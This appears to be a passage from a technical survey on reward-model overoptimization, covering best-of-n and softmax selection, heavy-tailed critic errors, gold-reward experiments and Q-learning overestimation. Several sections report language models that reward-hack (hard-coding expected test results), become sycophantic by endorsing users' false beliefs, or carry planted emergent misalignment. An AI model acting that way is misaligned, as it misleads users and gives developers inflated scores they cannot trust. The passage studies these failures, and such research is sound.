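Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true reward from softmax weighting is the covariance between true reward and the normalised weight. This formula also applies when one reward sets the weights and another measures the result. For normal distributions, average true reward rises by σ_r²/β and average error by σ_e²/β, so softmax weighting splits its gain in the same ratio as best-of-n. With both standard deviations at 1 and β = 0.8, the average score rises by 2.50, of which 1.25 is true reward and the rest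 is error, the same as with best-of-16. Lowering β or raising n increases both parts but leaves their ratio unchanged.

Hu and Tang tested this kind of arithmetic on language models that were selecting instructions rather than training data. They had Qwen models rewrite their own task instructions, producing four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on the same 600 questions. They then repeatedly split the questions in two, using one part to pick the best of each four rewrites and the other to measure its real advantage over the average rewrite. With 16 questions used for selection, the winner's real advantage was between 1% and 51% of its advantage on those questions, depending on the setting. The normal model predicted these fractions with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings and several sizes of question set. Using the actual distribution of effects reduced the error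 to 0.034. The normal model overestimated these fractions where a few rewrites were disastrous.

Work on reward models also provides some support for the normal case. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They conclude that optimising against such a reward model behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback.

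### Overestimation is not yet harm

The winner in the first example is overrated by 1.25 points, but it is still 1.25 points better than an average candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, distinguishes overestimation, the difference between the winner's estimate and its true value, from regret, the difference in true value between the best option and the one selected. With 16 candidates and an error standard deviation of 1, overestimation is 1.25 and regret is 0.52, since a perfect critic would have selected an answer worth 1.77. A critic whose only error is adding 5 points to every answer overestimates the winner by 5 points but has zero regret.

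True reward also keeps rising with n in the table, even for the worse critic. A developer who trains on the winners would overestimate their quality, but would still be right to prefer them to random candidates. The main problems are wasted samples and misleading progress reports. If all prompts share a cutoff, those on which the critic is noisy will also be overrepresented in the training data.

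True reward always rises here because every candidate's error comes from the same normal distribution, whatever the candidate's quality. A higher score therefore always indicates a higher expected true reward.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Critics are usually more accurate on answers that resemble their training data. Suppose 90% of candidates are familiar to the critic, with an average true reward of 0, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10% are unfamiliar, with an average true reward of −1, and the critic's errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. True reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each group.

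| Score | Share of candidates at this score that are unfamiliar | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 29% | 1.64 |
| 4 | 73% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.31 |

A familiar answer almost never scores 5, because it would need an exceptional true reward, an exceptional error or both, whereas an unfamiliar answer can reach 5 through error alone. Above a score of about 3, each extra point is stronger evidence that the answer is unfamiliar than that it is good.

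For best-of-n, the winners' average true reward, computed by numerical integration, is about 1.3 at n = 16, 1.4 at n = 64, 1.1 at n = 256 and 0.6 at n = 1,024. Their average score rises from 2.1 to 4.7 over the same range. This is called overoptimization, where more selection raises the score while true reward stalls or falls, so a developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress.

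With softmax weighting and unlimited candidates, lowering β from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the average score from 2.9 to 6.2, while true reward stays at about 0.87. True reward levels off here, whereas it declines under best-of-n, because the softmax target also favours extreme scores that few finite samples contain, and even an unfamiliar answer's score carries some information. With a finite set of candidates, softmax weighting approaches best-of-n as β falls, and its true reward approaches that of best-of-n.

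A higher score can mean a lower average true reward even when the unfamiliar answers are as good on average as the familiar ones. If both groups have a mean true reward of 0, the average true reward at scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 1.41, 1.59, 1.11 and 1.03. The fall is smaller than when the unfamiliar answers are worse, but unequal errors alone are enough to cause it. *Decision System Engineering* also attributes best-of-n overoptimization to taking a maximum or ranking when errors have unequal spread.

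### Rare, very large errors

Best-of-n selection can favour overrated answers even when the critic is usually accurate, if its rare errors are large. Suppose that a critic scores answers perfectly, except that one answer in 1,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 points. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a correlation of 0.95 with true reward. An overrated answer is selected 1.6% of the time at n = 16 and 64% of the time at n = 1,024. The average true reward of the selected answers falls from 2.2 at n = 256 to about 1.4 at n = 1,024.

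In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens in the limit as the cutoff on the score rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme values are rare but not negligible. They assume that error is independent of true reward and has a much heavier tail than true reward, along with some technical conditions. They prove that the average true reward of the answers above the cutoff then returns to the base policy's average, so selection gives no improvement in the limit. An extreme score is most likely to come from one huge error, which can occur in an answer of any quality.

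Limiting KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that gives a probability of roughly c/t to outputs scoring above t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. These outputs raise the average score by at least about c. As t increases, their probability falls and the policy's divergence from the base policy approaches zero. So for any average score, however high, some policy reaches it with almost no divergence. If true reward has a light tail, such a policy gains almost none of it.

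When scores are heavy-tailed, the softmax target doesn't exist, because the average of exp(r̂/β) over the base policy is infinite at every temperature. In a large but finite sample, one example with an extreme score can receive nearly all of the weight. Even moderate errors matter at low temperatures, because an error of e in an example's score multiplies its weight by exp(e/β). An overestimate of 2 points multiplies the weight by about 7 at β = 1 and by about 3,000 at β = 0.25. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the loss of true reward to this exponential, and add that Bradley-Terry training doesn't limit the size of the errors.

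The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that true reward then rises without limit as selection gets stricter, as in the normal example, provided that true reward has no upper limit. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, but the chat model was so unlikely to write the ones they found that exploiting them would require a large divergence to gain a few hundredths of a point.

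Light-tailed errors are not enough to make selection safe, because in practice the errors probably depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a critic that is exact on very good and very bad answers but noisy on answers within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. High scores still come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so stricter selection cannot raise average true reward above 1 standard deviation. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the middle band.) They suggest that this general kind of dependence explains why developers see overoptimization with reward models whose scores appear light-tailed.

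### Errors that favour a trait

Many of a critic's errors are systematic. If annotators like answers that agree with the user, a reward model trained on their choices will tend to overrate agreement, and these errors don't average out across candidates that share the trait. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when selection makes such a trait more common. In the paper, sycophancy means endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

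Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. For best-of-n, the trait's share among the winners differs from its share in the base policy by

n · Cov(g, F^(n−1)),

where F is the answer's score quantile and the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. For softmax weighting, the change is

Cov(g, exp(r̂/β)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the trait's original share and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r̂/β) for answers with and without it. Both formulas are exact for the ideal target distributions. In each case, selection amplifies the trait if answers that have it receive more weight on average, which usually means that they are overrepresented among the high scorers.

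Suppose that 20% of a model's answers to some prompt are sycophantic, and that their scores have the same distribution as those of the other answers, but shifted up by half a point. Softmax weighting raises the sycophantic share to 29% at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.5 and 65% at β = 0.25. The critic's bias is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the strength of selection. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a trait hardly spreads if the base policy almost never shows it. A model that is confident of the facts, for example, gives few sycophantic answers that could be selected.

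Weak selection favours a trait when answers with it score higher on average than answers without it. With strong selection, the top of the distribution matters more, and the direction can reverse. In the earlier example, the unfamiliar answers score one point lower on average, so best-of-2 reduces their share from 10% to 7%. But because their scores vary more, they make up 16% of the winners at n = 16 and more than four-fifths at n = 1,024. A developer who tests for a bias at small n can therefore be wrong about its direction at large n.

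Shapira and colleagues trace the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections to the annotators. If Bradley-Terry fits the annotators' choices, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correction. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose all corrections are equally good. Four-fifths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 65% of the time, while the rest endorse something dangerous and win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of comparisons, but its average score is 0.09 lower than the corrections' score. Strong selection would still favour agreement, because the better four-fifths of the agreeing answers outscore every correction.

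To see how common such gaps are, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but that does little to protect users whose questions are among the 30 to 40%.

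They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of selection, using best-of-n at answer time. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the prediction carried over to some extent between models. A version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting model, which fits the account but doesn't isolate the cause. None of these tests trained a model on the selected answers.

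### Scores that already allow for error

A good objection to the whole argument is that it assumes scores scatter around the true reward. A critic's score could instead be the average true reward of all the candidates it can't distinguish, which statisticians call the posterior mean. Candidates with a score of s then have an average true reward of s, so the error averages zero at every score, and selecting on the score can't produce a positive average error. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of this kind to correct the optimizer's curse.

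In the first normal example, the posterior mean is half the raw score. Replacing each raw score with its posterior mean removes the overestimate, since the best of 16 then has a score of 1.25 and a true value of 1.25. But halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer trains on the same answer as before and the regret stays the same.

Adjusting the scores does more when errors are unequal. In the example with two groups, a critic given each answer's group would score a familiar answer at 0.8 times its raw score. An unfamiliar answer with a raw score of 5 would get only 0.2, less than the 0.8 for a familiar answer with a raw score of 1. Best-of-1,024 would select answers worth about 2.9 using these adjusted scores, compared with 0.6 using the raw scores.

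The objection is correct, but learned critics rarely satisfy its condition. Bradley-Terry training isn't designed to estimate a posterior mean, and it keeps widening the score gap if one kind of answer wins every comparison. Value functions come closer because regression with squared error is designed to estimate an average outcome, but training them on their own overestimates of later states can compound the error.

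Calibration must also hold among the answers to a single prompt, because best-of-n selects from those answers. Reward scores could match true rewards on average across all prompts and still be too extreme on prompts where the critic is noisy, so best-of-n could still select overrated answers on those prompts.

Good results on held-out data don't rule out this bias either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined the standard method of using predictive models both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. They simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no policy could do better than random assignment, yet the method estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that the false gain can be arbitrarily large even if the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data, and separate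 models choose and evaluate the policy. One cause is regularisation, which reduces overfitting by pulling a model's predictions towards zero where data are scarce. The resulting bias is small on average over the original data, but a new policy can concentrate on the cases where it is large. By the same reasoning, rescoring the selected examples with a second reward model would remove independent noise but not a bias that both models share.

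Training on the selected answers makes it harder to keep the critic calibrated. Reweighting answers by score alone would preserve calibration, because the mix of true rewards at each score would stay the same. A neural network doesn't reproduce that reweighting exactly, and it may carry features of the selected answers into new answers whose quality doesn't match. A critic calibrated on the base policy's answers can therefore overrate the trained model's answers.

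Finally, even a perfect posterior mean of the annotators' approval is not a posterior mean of true reward. If annotators reward agreement with false beliefs, selection will favour sycophantic answers even when the critic predicts the annotators' choices without bias.

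## Language-model experiments with stronger selection

Whether stronger selection lowers true reward depends on how wrong a critic is about the answers it scores highest, and theory alone can't determine that. Experimenters have to increase selection step by step and measure true reward at each step. Human ratings are too expensive for this because the differences are small, so each step needs many rated answers. Most researchers therefore use a second reward model instead of human judges.

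### The gold-reward design

These experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judge, and its score counts as the true reward r. It labels pairs of answers, and smaller reward models are trained on the labels. The experimenter then selects answers by a small model's score r̂ and evaluates them with the gold model. Gold scores are easy to compute, so both r̂ and r are available at every strength of selection.

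The gold model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human comparisons. The critics had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most were trained on 90,000 comparisons. The labels always favored the answer that the gold model scored higher, so they contained no noise. The candidates came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The design measures how far a critic departs from its judge, the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as its main limitation, and one of their examples illustrates it. The prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the one a small critic scored highest was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which the critic scored much higher than "A sponge" but the gold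 model scored at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

### The rise and fall of true reward

For best-of-n at answer time, Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL.

Here α and β are constants fitted to each critic, and β is not the softmax temperature. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

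| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad as n varies, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. A developer with this critic would get nine-tenths of the possible gain from 16 candidates and would lose little by drawing 1,000.

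Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

The formula's two terms correspond roughly to two kinds of error. Independent, normally distributed errors lower the slope α but never make true reward fall as d increases, so the term βd² measures a departure from that case. Gao and colleagues attribute this departure mainly to answers unlike those in the critic's training data, because the critic's scores are less closely related to quality for such answers.

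Larger critics had a smaller β and reached higher peaks, and both constants changed smoothly with the critic's size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, critics of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

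In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy didn't exploit the critic faster. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from selection. But their true rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the critic overestimated those rewards by almost the same amount.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies against the same critics with PPO. True reward again rose and then fell, this time along the curve d(α − β log d), so overoptimization occurs in training as well as in selection at answer time. PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when optimization was measured by the critic's score instead of KL divergence. PPO began with a larger gap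 between the critic's score and true reward but peaked at a higher true reward.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and critics of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew answers to 1,000 varied prompts from a public chatbot-comparison dataset and had the gold model compare 300 pairs for each prompt. They then trained critics for one pass over between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

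For testing, they used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each critic, they tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average true reward. They repeated this with softmax weighting of the same answers. In both cases, the peak gain in true reward grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The table gives R², the share of variation that each formula explains, for some of their settings.

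| Critic | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | softmax | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In all settings with exact labels, R² for √log M was between 0.970 and 0.992. With noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963.

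The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It barely distinguishes √log M from log M, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range, and for the smallest critic the difference in fit was not statistically significant. Under either formula, growth slows sharply as M increases. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, while collecting another 300,000 raises it only to 3.65, less than a tenth of the earlier increase.

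Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The curve therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts, and a developer who collected more pairs for the same prompts might see less improvement.

### Why the gain has a ceiling

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model. It contains a large universe of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them admissible. The base policy picks among the admissible answers without regard to reward, while the new policy can use M comparisons and may move at most K nats from the base policy. Its gain in true reward is then at most

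σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound.

The limit from K uses a standard inequality. For any function f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Let f be t times the reward's excess over its mean, for some positive t. Under the base policy the reward is normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

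gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice, t = √(2K)/σ, makes the right-hand side σ√(2K). A softmax tilt of a perfectly accurate normal score reaches this limit exactly.

The limit from M comes from the number of answers the data can cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the mean. The policy can't do better than always choosing the best of the answers it has information about, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m). A slightly more careful version of this step gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

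Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset by comparing every pair among √(2M) answers, which reveals their full order. With large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, even when the labels are noisy.

The model suggests raising the KL budget in step with log(pM). For best-of-n, whose divergence is about log n − 1, n would then grow in proportion to pM, the number of relevant comparisons. The rule is hard to apply because p is a simplified stand-in for how well comparisons on one prompt inform another, and the experiments don't measure it.

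The theory also leaves out generalisation, which is the purpose of reward models. It assumes that a comparison provides no information about answers outside it. But every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the critics could succeed only by generalising from features of other answers. Taken literally, the counting argument implies no gain on those prompts. The good fit is evidence for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the proof identifies the cause.

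The experiment has three further limits. No human judged any answer. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n for each critic using the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They also didn't train a policy, so their results describe only the target distributions of best-of-n and softmax training.

### Policies trained under a gold judge

Gao and colleagues used their PPO curve to estimate what repeated rounds would achieve if developers collected new comparisons and retrained the critic each time. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up across rounds, splitting a total distance d into k rounds raises the final true reward by βd log k. New comparisons would therefore offset much of the decline but wouldn't recover the reward lost to the critic's ordinary noise.

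Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained with PPO. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and for most methods true reward improved little after the third. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the safest choice. Using each round's model as the next base policy is riskier, because policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover.

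In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied training on both chosen and rejected answers. At each step the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a critic picked the better one, and the policy learned from the pair through DPO. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, and it agreed with held-out votes 79% of the time. The critics had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Some gave a verdict at once, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

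The reasoning critics agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct critics did on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the direct critics reached a higher peak score from that judge. Further training also raised one reasoning critic's accuracy on the fixed stories from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version produced a worse policy.

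This weakens a hopeful earlier result from Gao and colleagues, who found some evidence that critics with the same validation loss withstand selection equally well, whatever their size and training data. They compared reward models of only one type. Across different types of critic, accuracy on a fixed dataset is evidently a poor guide to what happens once the policy produces new kinds of answers.

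Training for longer also reduced quality in some runs. Raychev and colleagues report Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry rewards on another scale. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning critic of the same size, the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with an untuned version of the critic was at 542 at the same step. Across the eight comparisons, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak with reasoning critics and 60 with direct critics.

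Increasing the critic's size helped even when the critic was already bigger than the policy. In the ratings that cover all configurations, the 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a direct critic of the same size and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

The gold ratings may be unreliable. In one of the successful runs, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The gold judge was also a direct critic from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the direct critics, which did better in the comparison. When Raychev and colleagues showed 80 pairs of stories to a different, larger judge, it preferred the direct critics' policies in only 42. Falls in the gold rating within a single run are better evidence of overoptimization than the ranking of the two kinds of critic.

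### True correctness after training on winners

Programming tasks allow a more direct measurement because tests can check the trained model's output without a gold model. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on its own solutions to programming problems. Every training set contained 1,300 of these solutions and the same set of reference solutions. Only the share of the 1,300 that passed every test varied. They repeated the experiment with 23 random seeds and tested the models on 470 new problems.

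| Share of training solutions that were correct | Gain on new problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. If this holds elsewhere, the effect of stronger selection on a trained model depends on whether it raises or lowers the share of good answers among those selected. A critic with rare but very large errors would lower that share at large n. The experiment doesn't test such a critic, because Zhou and colleagues inserted the wrong solutions themselves. A learned critic's mistakes tend to share some feature that the critic scores highly, and a model may learn a shared feature more readily than scattered bugs.

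Sampling more candidates helped only when the filter was accurate. Going from 8 to 32 candidates per problem raised the score by 1.62 points when the filter required every test to pass. With a filter that accepted partly correct programs, the extra candidates had no measurable effect, and strict filtering of 8 candidates gave a better model than loose filtering of 32. Accepting wrong solutions mattered much more than discarding correct ones. Discarding three-quarters of the correct solutions changed the score by only 0.03 points when enough remained to fill the training set. The score fell by 1.58 points when wrong solutions made up a quarter of the data.

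In a second task, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote small video games from short descriptions. Zhou and colleagues kept the games that launched without errors, added them to 111 reference games and retrained the model. They did this three times. On game types that were not in the training data, the share of games that launched rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%.

They then repeated the first round with a filter that accepted 887 of 888 candidates. Of the 67 games this filter supplied for training, 54 didn't launch. The resulting model succeeded 8.6% of the time, about the same as before training. Almost all of the first round's gain therefore came from selection, which a comparison with the starting model alone could not have shown.

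### Models with planted faults

Selection can also change behaviour that its score doesn't measure. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They planted a known fault in an open model by fine-tuning it on bad examples. They then had the model answer new prompts, trained it on answers chosen by various methods, and measured the fault again. They made 108 faulty models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

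The experiments used language models with four kinds of planted fault. Reward-hacking models cheat on tasks, for example by hard-coding the expected results of a test. Models with emergent misalignment are trained on bad advice in a narrow area, such as risky financial tips, and become harmful more widely. A third group relies on a false cue, the mention of "ambiance" in restaurant reviews. Sycophantic models confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, because they were trained only on examples in which the user's answer was correct and the model confirmed it.

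Two of the methods choose among several candidates. One draws three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model itself. The other generates answers with different decoding procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model ranks highest. Other methods keep answers that agree across formats, have the model revise a draft, or add the model's own grade to a single answer. A further run is the most relevant here because it used ordinary best-of-n training, keeping the answer that a public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored highest.

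The most important comparison is with a control without selection, for which Africa and Mani generated one answer per prompt by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. They trained on these answers in the same way. The table gives the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | One answer, no selection | Model's own probability | Ranking model | Reward model |
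|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −2.8 | −27.7 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| False cue | +1.2 | +2.2 | −3.9 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 | −1.7 | +1.5 |

Training on one unselected answer, the control, reduced reward hacking slightly more than training on answers selected by the reward model, so the selection of honest answers does not appear to explain the reduction. Only the ranking method did much better than the control, perhaps because its candidates came from different decoding procedures and were more varied.

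Varying the number of candidates gave similar results. Africa and Mani tried three methods on one model with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates, and a single candidate reduced reward hacking as much, or nearly as much, as larger numbers did. The individual figures are noisy. The reported starting rate of 22.78% and the sizes of the changes fit a test with 41 hacked answers out of 180, so a relative change of 22% would be only nine answers. These results can't establish the best number of candidates, but they show no sign that stronger selection reduces hacking more.

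When Africa and Mani sorted candidates by score, the rate of the fault usually varied by less than 10 percentage points from the bottom tenth to the top tenth, so selecting by score could do little to change it.

Sycophancy is the exception, falling in only 2 of 20 runs with reward-model selection, which would be rare if increases and decreases were equally likely. In the control, it fell in 6 of 20 runs, and the average change was close to zero. This suggests that selection itself made the models more sycophantic, but the difference between 2 and 6 runs out of 20 could easily be chance. Direct comparisons with the control were also inconclusive for most of the other methods. Only the method that keeps answers that agree across formats raised sycophancy significantly more than the control, by 7.2 points.

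Some of the difference may also come from decoding, because the control used greedy decoding while most of the selection methods sampled their candidates at a temperature of 0.7. Africa and Mani point out that the revision method also starts from a greedy draft and still raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. This is some evidence against the decoding explanation, but it suggests that the increase came from the revision step, which doesn't select by score.

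Averaged over the five main methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without earlier preference training and fell by 0.2 points in the version with it. Results also differed by model size. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. Each combination of model and method had only one run at that size, and the unselected control covered only smaller models, so the cause of the reversal is unknown.

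### What unselected training does on its own

In theory, a model that trains on fair samples of its own output stays the same on average. Real controls depart from this. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and many sampling settings exclude unlikely ones, so the training data differ from the model's usual output even when no critic has selected them. Training on one kind of prompt can also change how a model behaves on another. Africa and Mani suspect that the prompts and the style of the answers explain much of the fall in reward hacking, but they leave the cause open.

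Training a model on its own unselected answers can have a large effect, and the effect can be positive or negative. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on a coding benchmark after training on its own raw answers. No one checked or ranked the answers, but the method depends on particular temperature and truncation settings. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model got worse at coding when it trained on unfiltered answers and better when it first filtered them with its own checks. In the video-game experiment, training on nearly unselected answers made no difference. A developer therefore can't assume that the control would have shown no effect.

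Random rewards provide a similar control for reinforcement learning. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which random rewards raised the maths score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplifies habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark, which would explain why, given the first 60% of a problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

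*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) favours an explanation based on what the starting model can already do. It describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The model's maths performance improved when a maths instruction came before the tokens, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without one. The instruction evidently prompted some useful behaviour, which even random updates could reinforce.

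For best-of-n training, the cleanest version of the random-choice control that Lambert recommends picks one of the same n candidates at random for each prompt, which keeps the prompts, temperature and amount of training the same. If a filter leaves some prompts without an accepted answer, the control should omit those prompts too. The difference between the starting model and the control is then the effect of self-training, and the difference between the control and the best-of-n model is the effect of selection.

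Africa and Mani's control is less clean than this one because of greedy decoding, but subtracting its effect also changes how to interpret their result. Training on the reward model's choices lowered reward hacking by 6.2 points and raised sycophancy by 1.5 compared with the starting model. Compared with the control, it raised both, reward hacking by 0.9 points and sycophancy by 2.2.

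## Critics that predict long-run value

A reward model scores a finished answer, and its training data usually stay fixed while a policy learns from its scores. A critic in robot control predicts the rewards that follow an action, and it usually learns partly from its own predictions. An overestimate can therefore distort the choice of training examples and also become part of the target for the critic's next update.

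### How overestimates accumulate

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known method of this kind. When action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Researchers call this use of the critic's own estimates bootstrapping. It lets the critic learn from single steps without waiting for the task to end. But the maximum tends to pick an action whose value the critic overestimates, so each target tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

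Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much the maximum of several estimated action values overestimates the true maximum. If n actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the maximum is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions and ε = 0.1, that is 0.067. If the best action's true value is more than 2ε above the others, the bias is zero, because no error can change which action has the highest estimate.

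Let b be the average bias of the maximum in one state. The first round of updates passes γb back to the preceding states. In the next round the estimates already contain this excess, so the updates pass back γ(b + γb), and the total tends to

γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ).

The table uses b = 1.77, the average maximum for 16 equally good actions whose estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.

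| γ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 13.5 | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| 0.99 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 111 | 175 |

This is close to a worst case because it assumes a task that never ends, equally good actions in every state, and new errors of the same size in every round. In a 10-step task, the bias can pass through at most 10 states.

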